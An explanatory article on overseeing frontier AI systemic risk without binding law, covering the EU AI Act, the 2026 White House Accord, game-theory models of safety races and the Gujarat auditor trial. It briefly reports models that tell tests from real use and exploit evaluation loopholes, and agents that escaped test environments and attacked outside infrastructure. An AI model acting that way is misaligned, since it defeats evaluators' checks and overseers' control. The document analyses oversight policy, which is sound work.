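# Oversight of systemic risk from frontier AI without binding regulation

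## What systemic risk means and how voluntary oversight is meant to work

Oversight of frontier AI means checking whether the companies that build the most capable AI models keep those models from causing severe harm. In aviation and nuclear power, a public regulator does most of this checking under a statute. Much of the world has no such statute for frontier AI, and oversight there depends on companies' public pledges, the safety policies they write for themselves, outside testers they invite, and government institutes that examine models by agreement. For example, on 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, a one-page voluntary agreement on safety controls. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) wrote that the accord made industry self-regulation Washington's formal response to an alarming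 run of AI safety failures.

### The models and the risks

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but not a program that only reads mammograms. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, so a model at the frontier this year may well have fallen behind it by next year. Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security or society that arises from the capabilities or reach of the most capable models.

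The EU AI Act defines systemic risk more exactly, in Article 3, point 65, as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the businesses that build on a model and their customers. "High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed those shown by the most advanced models.

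High-impact capabilities are hard to measure, so under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about twelve days to do that many. The European Commission can also classify a model by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and it can change the threshold. According to the Commission's guidance on the Act, a model's autonomy or use of tools can determine how it is classified.

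The EU AI Act's definitions have some gaps. Read literally, the definition of high-impact capabilities stops covering a model once rivals overtake it, even though the model is no less able than before to help someone build a weapon (the compute presumption should catch most such models). Article 3 also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Yet according to Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, systemic risks can arise throughout a model's lifecycle, and a developer may use a model internally long before releasing it to the public.

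In finance, systemic risk is the danger that one institution's failure spreads through loans, shared investments and panic until the whole system stops working, as nearly happened after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. The danger comes from the connections between banks, so no single bank has to be especially dangerous. Under the AI Act, systemic risk comes from what a model can do. A model that gave a small group the means to start an epidemic would pose a systemic risk even if no other AI company were affected. The Act's reference to the value chain partly overlaps with the financial meaning, since a flaw in a model that thousands of businesses have built on reaches all of them at once. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in a third way. It reserves "systemic risks" for effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, and classes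 weapons and cyberattacks as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction.

Three dangers dominate the debate about frontier models. One is that a model will supply expertise that an attacker lacks for biological or chemical weapons. In 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards (measures that lower risk, such as refusing dangerous requests) because, Bengio and colleagues report, testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The companies considered this possibility enough reason to act, although the tests had not shown that the models would give such help.

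The risk of cyberattack is better documented. In a comment published with Pacing the Frontier (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies, the computer scientist Dawn Song cited two sets of tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, in which AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) found and exploited vulnerabilities in real software. Loss of control means that a system acts in ways its operators did not intend and cannot readily stop. According to The News' *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their testing area in July 2026 and attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of these examples caused society-wide harm. They show how such harm might begin, and people disagree about how far one can extrapolate from them.

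### From promise to consequence

Voluntary oversight depends on six steps. A company promises in public to limit severe risks. It writes a safety framework, which is its published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits them. It tests its models, lets an outsider check the work, and publishes the results. Finally, it faces consequences if it falls short. Under a statute, those consequences would be fines or court orders; without one, they have to come from customers, employees, courts, the press or the threat of future legislation.

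A voluntary commitment is a promise that no law requires, and it can fail because its wording is weak or because a company withdraws it. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, pointed out that the signatories of the White House Accord agreed only that companies "should" put its controls in place. Companies can also withdraw commitments easily. In 2018, after its employees protested against a military contract, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. By early 2025 it had dropped the pledge, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Peter Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, presents this as a warning about backtracking, though he allows that the change may have been justified. Part of the difficulty is that it can be hard to tell from outside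 whether a company revised a commitment for good reasons or for convenience.

Frameworks have become common, and Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company commits to applying stronger safeguards. But the company chooses the threshold, judges whether a model has reached it and can rewrite the framework. A framework can therefore fail even when the company follows it, if the threshold is too high or so vague that no result would clearly cross it.

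Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and that they exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A reassuring result may mean that the model lacks an ability, or only that it did not display it during the test. The people who have to tell these apart usually work for the company that wants to release the model, which creates a conflict of interest. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes how the developer can end up as both the creator of the technology and its main assessor.

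An outside evaluator, an organisation that the developer does not own, is supposed to remedy that. But without a law, the evaluator sees only what the developer agrees to show. The Accord's signatories accepted independent auditors, but Business Standard notes that the agreement does not establish a common auditor or a single method of testing. It is also unsettled who should receive the auditors' findings. Congressman Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News. Government testing institutes, public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, have no product to sell, but they also need the developer's agreement to test. An evaluator also needs the trust of those who are meant to act on its findings. Eastland reports that Trump administration officials had been sceptical of the groups best suited to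 the job because of their ideological leanings, as many safety reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down.

Developers usually publish through a system card, a report issued with a model that describes its abilities, tests and safeguards. The developer decides what to include, and what it leaves out may become public only through a leak or a reporter. Basu recounts that on the day of the Accord, a New York Times investigation revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Better tests or a fuller system card would not necessarily have led the company to act, since people inside it already knew about the problem.

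Wildeford describes two consequences that need no new statute. One is public anger, backed by the threat of government action, which he concedes works only while people are paying attention. The other is liability for negligence. A court deciding whether a company took reasonable care will often look at what similar companies do. If most developers test before release whether their models can help with weapons, a developer that skipped the tests and caused harm would find its conduct hard to defend. A promise can therefore acquire some legal force because the industry keeps it. But where the whole industry's practice is weak, the comparison gives a court little basis for holding a careless company liable. Negligence suits also come after the damage, which may be tolerable for a faulty product but is little help if the damage is an epidemic.

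European Union law imposes risk-management obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission. In the United States, some states have passed laws, and in September 2026 California became the first to pass one on audit standards, according to The News. Congress had passed no statute on frontier safety by early December 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) describes a federal meeting on 3 December at which target dates were set for carrying out the voluntary Accord.

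### Four positions on how much the chain can bear

The Trump administration holds that AI companies should police themselves. The president called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", Basu reports, and he promised not to "stifle" the technology. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also presented working with AI companies as preferable to regulating them. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, argues that existing security laws would punish a company that neglected these problems. Safety advocates respond that such laws apply only after the damage is done, according to The News.

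The administration's position is less absolute than the slogans suggest, because the text Trump signed allows that it "may make sense" to turn the controls into law over time. Still, anyone who holds this position is making the fairly demanding prediction that companies will keep their promises even when doing so loses them money or a lead over a rival, and that they will find and disclose their own failures before outsiders do.

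Wildeford, writing from the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, sees voluntary practice as a step toward law, mainly because good regulation is hard to write in advance. Lawmakers would be addressing harms that nobody has studied well, using safety techniques that are still at an early stage, and a bad rule can do lasting damage. He cites the US National Environmental Policy Act, under which full environmental reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and delay clean-energy projects. If companies have already tried a practice, lawmakers have some evidence that a rule based on it would work. He argues that aviation developed this way, with airlines adopting technical standards through their industry associations and federal regulators later building on them.

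Wildeford also raises the main objections to his own view. The aviation industry had decades to improve and could learn from its crashes. Dam builders could learn from failures too. The 1911 collapse of the Austin Dam killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. A large enough AI disaster might leave no one alive to respond, and in the meantime companies that cut corners can gain on those that don't. So Wildeford expects binding rules to be necessary eventually, and perhaps earlier than they would usually come. If he is right, good practices should spread from company to company and then be written into law, with some backsliding where competitive pressure builds before the law is passed.

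The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit organisation, strongly supported the voluntary pledges that seven companies made in 2023 and hoped that binding measures would follow (*Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*). Its tone had changed a year later, when sixteen companies signed further commitments in Seoul. *AI Safety Newsletter #36* argued that binding legal requirements were necessary because companies could break voluntary commitments without serious repercussions and the profit motive would wear down even the best intentions. It suggested starting with legal duties on chip designers, chip manufacturers and cloud providers, because nobody can build a frontier model without the computing power they provide.

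Former OpenAI board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley reached a similar conclusion in an essay for The Economist. According to the newsletter's summary, they argue that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves and that government must regulate them as it does other industries. They draw on boardroom experience that few people have, though it comes from one company.

In a comment below the newsletter, a reader who claimed experience with voluntary commitments in other industries objected that abandoning a promise has worse consequences than this. The reader argued that the company looks untrustworthy to its own staff, may face claims for deceptive advertising and, once its shares trade publicly, may face claims from misled shareholders. Case histories can show how serious these consequences are in practice. The Center for AI Safety's position implies that they are minor, that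 companies abandon commitments when they become expensive, and that the same companies behave better where a law applies to them. The Center and Wildeford disagree mostly about whether practice can mature quickly enough to meet the danger.

The fourth position starts from the fact that national laws stop at the border. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that society may need the option to buy time. But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the same reasoning, that no single laboratory can risk slowing down by itself.

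The signatories therefore asked Washington to back joint international work on tools, for both engineers and governments, that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier". These would presumably include a way for rivals to verify that the others had slowed. The signatories did not ask for a slowdown now. Fortune (2026) described the tools as a means to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary", and OpenAI, in a response quoted in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

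Even companies willing to coordinate face a legal obstacle. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that an agreement among competitors on the pace of development could breach antitrust law unless the government grants a narrow waiver. A lawsuit already accuses four developers of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Amodei signed both the July statement and the White House Accord, which he called only "a start", so support for these positions overlaps.

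More than 60 online creators launched Team Human, a public campaign, on 3 October 2026. The Center for AI Safety reports that the campaign's supporters want an international agreement to slow AI down and keep humans in control. Unlike them, a signatory of Pacing the Frontier can consistently believe that development should continue at full speed today. Both groups would expect companies to restrain themselves only rarely and briefly, and would expect a law in one country to weaken once developers elsewhere pull ahead. The campaign's case also requires evidence that the danger is already great enough to justify slowing down.

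## Models and experiments on promises without penalties

Axios compared the position of the AI laboratories to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. The prisoner's dilemma is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Such models make explicit the conditions a promise needs to hold when no one enforces it, but they are far simpler than the AI industry and are a poor basis for forecasts. Experiments with real people and firms give some idea of whether those conditions matter in practice.

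### When a promise can hold without a penalty

The following example and its numbers are invented. Two companies are each developing a frontier model, and each chooses to be either careful or hasty. A careful company tests its model thoroughly and delays release if the tests go badly. The table gives their payoffs in arbitrary units of profit, with the first company's payoff first.

| | Second company careful | Second company hasty |
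|---|---|---|
| First company careful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First company hasty | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose that both companies promise to be careful and that they face this choice only once. If the second company is careful, the first earns 3 by being careful and 5 by being hasty. If the second is hasty, the first earns 0 by being careful and 1 by being hasty. The second company faces the same choice. Because the promises don't change any of the payoffs in the table, each company still does better by being hasty, whatever the other does. Both therefore end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

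Real companies release one model after another, so a company that cheats may lose its rival's cooperation later. Suppose the game repeats. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth today. It is low if a company is impatient or thinks the race may end soon. If a company values future profits as much as present ones but sees an 80% chance after each round that the race will continue, d is 0.8. The chance in each round that a company notices its rival's haste is q. Once that happens, both companies are hasty from then on.

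A company that is hasty for one round gains 5 − 3 = 2 at once. With probability q its rival notices, and the company then earns 1 instead of 3 in every later round. The present value of losing 2 in every later round is 2d + 2d² + 2d³ and so on, which adds up to 2d/(1 − d). Care pays at least as well as haste if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

q × 2d/(1 − d) ≥ 2, which simplifies to d ≥ 1/(1 + q).

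A company that plans to be hasty until its rival notices faces the same threshold. If rivals always notice haste, d must be at least 0.5. If they notice it a quarter of the time, d must be at least 0.8, and if they notice it one time in ten, at least about 0.91. If d reflects only the chance that the race continues, the companies expect the race to last two, five and eleven rounds at these thresholds. When q = 0.25 and d = 0.7, which is below the threshold, a company that is always careful earns 10 in present value, while one that is hasty until its rival notices earns about 11.8.

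This derivation assumes that a company cannot infer its rival's haste from its own payoffs. Taken literally, the payoffs in the table would reveal that haste at once and make q equal to 1, because a careful company earns 3 against a careful rival and 0 against a hasty one. The assumption makes sense if payoffs arrive late or depend on much else. A company that loses customers, for example, may not know whether its rival skipped safety tests or built a better product. The derivation also leaves out false alarms, which could end cooperation between two careful companies.

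Care is possible above the threshold but not guaranteed. If two companies each expect the other to be hasty, both will be hasty at any value of d, because a company gains nothing by being careful alone. A voluntary public promise can help by giving each company some reason to expect care from the other, but only if the companies are patient enough and likely enough to notice cheating.

A penalty can deter haste even in a single round with no future. Suppose an authority fines a hasty company an amount F whenever it detects the haste, which it does with probability q. Against a careful rival, haste now earns 5 − qF on average and care earns 3, so care earns at least as much if F is at least 2/q. The fine has to be at least 2 if the authority always detects haste, and at least 8 if q is 0.25. A fine of that size also makes haste the worse choice against a hasty rival, so a company has reason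 to be careful even if it doesn't trust its rival. The required fine doesn't depend on d, so it deters even a company that believes the race is nearly over.

A fine of 8 exceeds the 5 that haste earned, so it deters only a company with other assets to lose, and at q = 0.1 the fine would have to be 20. A smaller fine can still help when the game is repeated. With q = 0.25, a fine of 4, half of what a single round requires, lowers the necessary d from 0.8 to about 0.57, provided that the authority keeps fining haste after cooperation has ended. A low q weakens both the fine and a rival's response as deterrents, so a law with poor inspection has some of the same weakness as a promise that nobody checks.

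### Races, pledges and badly placed rules

In the invented example, the two companies are equally able and each has only two choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race among any number of teams, in which the winner's AI determines the outcome for everyone. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

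A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability μ represents how much skill matters compared with reducing safety. When μ is large, giving up a little safety rarely changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster with n teams is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. The risk rises with enmity (e) and the number of teams, and falls as skill matters more (μ). With e = 1 and μ = 2, two teams would take full precautions and face no risk, but five would face a 60% risk.

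Surprisingly, information can make disaster more likely. If each of those two teams learns its own capability, the risk rises from zero to 33%, and if both teams learn both capabilities, it rises to about 42%. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions to stay ahead. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for every team to know all the capabilities than to know only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams gamble and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner.

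This need not conflict with the invented example, in which companies are more likely to keep their promises when they can see more. Companies in that example learn whether a rival has been careful, while those in the race learn how capable a rival is. A system card usually contains some of both kinds of information. If the race model is right, publishing capability results could make rivals less careful, while publishing evidence about safeguards would make promises easier to check. The model includes no promises or later rounds, so it cannot show whether the second effect would outweigh the first. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams build trust, merge, or agree to move away from the equilibrium when it is particularly dangerous.

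Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) added promises to a model of an AI race in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Two developers race over about 100 rounds for a large prize. Each can pay for safety precautions or ignore them and move faster, at 1.5 times the speed in the main calculations. A developer that ignores precautions has some probability of a disaster, in which it loses all its gains. The calculations track a population of 100 developers, who tend to copy whichever strategies earn more, so none of them has to work out an optimal plan.

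Before racing, two developers can pledge to follow safety precautions, and the pledge takes effect only if both agree. A developer that pledges and then ignores the precautions can incur a sanction that slows it down. Either the other developer imposes the sanction, which also slows the developer imposing it, or an outside institution does. A developer that never pledged faces no sanction.

At that speed, the results fall into three bands according to the probability of disaster. Above about 78%, self-interest is enough to make developers safe. Between about 33% and 78%, developers would do better if all were safe, but each is tempted to cut corners. Below about 33%, developers as a group earn more by taking the risk. Sanctioned pledges moved behaviour toward what was best for the group in the two lower bands and left it safe in the highest. In the lower part of the middle band, they led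 to less unsafe development than punishment alone for most of the punishment costs and effects calculated. In the lowest band, they did not deter risks that were worth taking, whereas punishing every unsafe developer would have deterred those risks where punishment had a low cost and a large effect.

In the lower part of the middle band, the successful strategy was to pledge, keep the pledge and punish a partner who broke it, but to ignore precautions when facing a developer who refused to pledge. Refusing therefore gave a developer no advantage over an otherwise careful rival. But if punishment was weak or put a heavy burden on the punisher, some developers did well by pledging and then cheating.

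The paper's title makes it sound more favourable to unenforced promises than it is. Developers in the model choose freely whether to join, but face sanctions if they join and cheat. Han and colleagues suggest that companies could use legal contracts to impose these sanctions. The White House Accord has no such penalty, so it is closer to the case in which punishment is weak and some developers cheat.

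Their warning about over-regulation also depends on whose losses they count. In their payoffs, a disaster wipes out the risk-taking developer's gains but does the public no harm, so a race with a 30% chance of disaster can count as one in which haste is best for the group. With systemic risk, most of the loss would fall on people outside the race. Counting those losses would shrink the range in which haste is acceptable, perhaps to almost nothing. This objection applies less to the finding that enforceable pledges reduce cheating, because that finding rests on the developers' own incentives.

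Han and colleagues also point out that a vaccine maker can collect its prize only after the authorities approve the product on evidence of safety, whereas an AI developer can usually deploy its model without such approval. In the invented example, an approval requirement would shrink the payoff of 5 from haste, because a company that skipped its tests could not sell its model.

A legal duty can also make matters worse if it falls on the wrong firm. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled a developer of a general-purpose AI model and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The two firms first agree on how to split the revenue. The developer then brings the product to some level of safety, which the specialist can raise. Revenue grows in proportion to the final level of safety. Each firm's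 costs grow with the square of the safety it adds, so each improvement is more expensive than the one before.

The proofs set every cost and revenue constant to 1. If the firms also split the revenue evenly, each firm adds 0.25 without regulation, and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. If a regulator then requires only the specialist to reach 0.49, the developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist must reach 0.49 or leave the market. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. The developer's payoff rises from about 0.19 to 0.245, and the specialist's falls from about 0.19 to almost nothing.

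Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, there is always a standard below the unregulated level that reduces safety in this way, as long as both firms receive a share of the revenue. No standard at or above the unregulated level can have this effect. The loss in this example is tiny, but they find that it grows when the developer takes a larger share of the revenue. In a version with three specialists, where firms also invest in performance, a standard for specialists alone reduced safety in two of the three areas of use.

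The result is much better when the regulator binds both firms. With the same numbers, suppose the developer has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product has to reach 1. Safety doubles, and each firm's payoff rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. The firms could not have achieved this with a promise. Once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn about 0.31 by stopping at 0.75 instead of going on to 1 as agreed. That would leave the developer with 0.125, less than it earns with no deal, so it would not invest. The law acts as a commitment device, making credible a promise that both firms wanted to make. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

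The model assumes that customers pay for safety and that firms always comply or leave the market. Customers may pay for a medical tool that makes fewer mistakes, but it is less obvious that they would pay extra for an AI model that is harder for others to turn into a weapon. It also leaves out competition between developers, so it cannot show how a legal standard would affect a race. Still, it gives a reason to doubt laws that regulate only the businesses using frontier models and leave the developers to their own promises.

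### What people and firms did in experiments

Models of this kind assume that everyone pursues their own payoff and expects others to do the same. Thomas Hobbes took a similar view in 1651 when he wrote that covenants without the sword are but words. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) examined the modern form of his claim, that people facing strong temptation cannot make credible commitments without an external enforcer. Their experiments concerned common-pool resources, such as fishing grounds, where whatever one user takes is unavailable to the others. They concluded that self-governance is possible.

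An earlier version of the work, also called *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, describes how this happens outside the laboratory. Fishers, herders and farmers who share irrigation water have repeatedly organised themselves and made credible commitments without relying on external authorities. They monitored one another and imposed their own sanctions on those who broke their commitments. Their success is encouraging evidence for industry self-regulation with real monitoring and sanctions, but much weaker evidence for promises alone. Other communities have failed and continued to overuse shared resources. Monitoring is also easier for fishers, who can often see one another's boats and catches, than for AI companies, which cannot see their rivals' training runs and internal tests.

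The strongest experimental evidence on outside checking comes from industrial pollution. Since 1996, a High Court scheme in the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial, run with the regulator, that took those choices away from some plants. The trial assigned all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, 233 to new rules and 240 to the old ones.

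Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about 900 US dollars at the time) from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed more closely with the repeat measurements earned more, on a scale from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, well below the cost of a full audit for most of them. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often did not take all the readings they reported.

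The repeat measurements showed that, under the old system, auditors hired by the plants often underreported pollution. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where a reading looks legal but not suspiciously low, when only 19% belonged there. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

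The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. These firms reported more pollution at plants that had not hired them. The improvement therefore came from the auditors' incentives, not from better firms joining the new scheme. Some false reporting remained, as auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of plants just under the limit for particulate matter, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

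Plants also polluted less once their auditors became more honest. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions.

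Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. When its inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%. An honest audit could therefore lead to severe punishment for a very dirty plant but made little difference to one slightly over the limit. This fits the invented example, in which a higher chance of detection changes behaviour only if detection has unpleasant consequences.

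Auditors in Gujarat worked under a legal mandate throughout. The regulator could close a plant that submitted no audit, and in the year before the trial it had cut off utilities at about 10% of the plants in the study at least once. The law applied equally to plants under the old and new rules, so the trial provides little evidence about what independent auditors would achieve without a law behind them. It does show that a law can achieve little when auditors depend on the firms they check. For 13 years before the trial, the scheme had licensed auditors, limited how many plants each team could audit and threatened to revoke licences for false reports. Yet the regulator found the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them. Despite the threat of closure, roughly 30% of the plants in the study submitted no audit in a given year. Some had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them,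 and others took the risk.

The trial also tested the four changes as a package, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus itself had an effect. The trial lasted only two years, and the colleges that checked the auditors might have started colluding with them over a longer period. Duflo and colleagues estimated costs of about 1,300 dollars per plant against benefits of 7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive. Gujarat officially adopted the reform in January 2015, according to a later summary by Duflo and colleagues.

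### How far the results carry over to AI companies

Only a few companies develop frontier models, and six of them signed the White House Accord. Members of a small group should find it easier to monitor one another and identify who broke an agreement. In most versions of the race model, having fewer teams also reduces risk. But one defection can end cooperation in a small group if each company is careful only while the others are, and a promise among six companies does not bind a seventh that enters later. Calculations about 100 developers who copy one another may be a poor guide to how a handful of executives who plan ahead and know each other personally will behave. Punishing a rival may also run into the antitrust problem that Amodei raised.

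Real companies' payoffs are much less clear than those in any of the models. In the invented example, both companies know that haste against a careful rival earns 5. If it earned only 2.5, perhaps because business customers prefer a developer with a good safety record, care would be the best response to a careful rival. The companies could then keep their promises without any penalty, provided they trusted each other. If a company believed that reaching some capability first would be worth 13, the discount factor needed to sustain care at q = 0.25 would rise from 0.8 to about 0.95. Executives at different companies may hold different beliefs about the payoffs, and each may be wrong. Cases in which companies changed their policies under competition give some indication of the payoffs they think they face.

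Irreversible harm is harder to fit into the models. In the repeated game, a company responds to its rival's haste in later rounds, which is too late if the first hasty release starts an epidemic. Fines have a similar problem, since no company could pay for damage on that scale. A company that takes the danger seriously also has its own reason to be careful, because a disaster would hurt it too. Armstrong and his co-authors include that reason in their model by giving every team a payoff of zero after a disaster, and the teams still cut corners. For harms of this kind, checks have to take place before release, and in many cases before a company starts using the AI model internally.

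Of the work described here, the Gujarat trial offers the most practical ideas for AI, partly because many outside evaluators also depend on the developer for access or money. AI companies could adopt much of the design without a statute. They could pay into a common fund, let someone else assign the evaluators and allow a second team to repeat a random share of the tests. But repeating a test is harder for a frontier model than for a factory. The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same methods, and could compare the results with a legal limit. Evaluators of frontier models have no comparable limit on how much help a model may give with a biological weapon, and a second team would need the same access to the model as the first. Each company would also have to agree in advance to a consequence for bad results that it could not later waive, whereas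 in Gujarat the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity.

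## What safety frameworks and public pledges commit companies to

Where no law sets a limit, auditors can hold frontier AI companies only to the limits the companies set for themselves, in joint pledges and in their own safety frameworks. How much an outsider can check therefore depends on how precisely companies word these documents.

### The three main pledges

On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nearly the same list appears, as "current best practices", in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the pledge that followed a year later. The companies promised to:

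- red-team their models, which means having people inside and outside the company try to make a model cause harm
- work toward sharing information about risks
- protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, so that whoever copies them has the model) from hackers and disloyal staff
- encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities
- help users recognise AI-generated sound and images
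- publish their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses
- give priority to research on risks to society
- build frontier models that help with the world's greatest challenges

These commitments barely address when a company should withhold a model. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text did not specify how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model, whether senior executives had to see the results first, or whether outsiders would test the final version. A company could find a serious danger, report it accurately and release the model anyway without violating the commitments. The commitments also applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which excluded all models already on the market.

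Ee and O'Brien saw more value in the promise to share information. Researchers had worried that antitrust law would limit rivals' cooperation on safety, and the White House's endorsement may have eased that worry. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developing and sharing safety practices.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. The commitments reaffirmed the practices of 2023 and also connected test results to decisions. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, to monitor how close its models were to those thresholds, and to explain how it would keep risks below them. It also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risks below the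 thresholds. Each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

The signatories kept considerable freedom. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times, qualifying risk assessment before and during training, the use of evaluation results, government input on thresholds, and the sharing of confidential details with governments. A company may withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. It can also change its approach as the science develops, as long as it publishes its reasons. Each company chooses the thresholds to which its promise not to deploy applies.

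Four more companies later joined, and twelve had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, had proposed such frameworks in 2023.

The White House Accord of September 2026 deals mainly with who checks a company's work. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports it under the drier title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits" at length. Each company is to:

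- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways
- empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls
- designate an independent committee of its board to receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and to make sure that the company acts on them

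Infosecurity Magazine notes that the wording on hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments. The Accord says that companies "should" set up these layers, which Eastland took as a sign of weakness. But the companies also declared that they were "committed to doing this" whether or not anyone required it, so the text is somewhat firmer than "should" suggests.

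The White House announced deadlines on 3 December 2026. CNA reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same day, they are to announce a process for introducing controls that monitor alignment. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet by that date to review compliance with the Accord. The auditor may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The board review is worded more weakly than the other steps, although it is the only one that covers compliance with the Accord as a whole.

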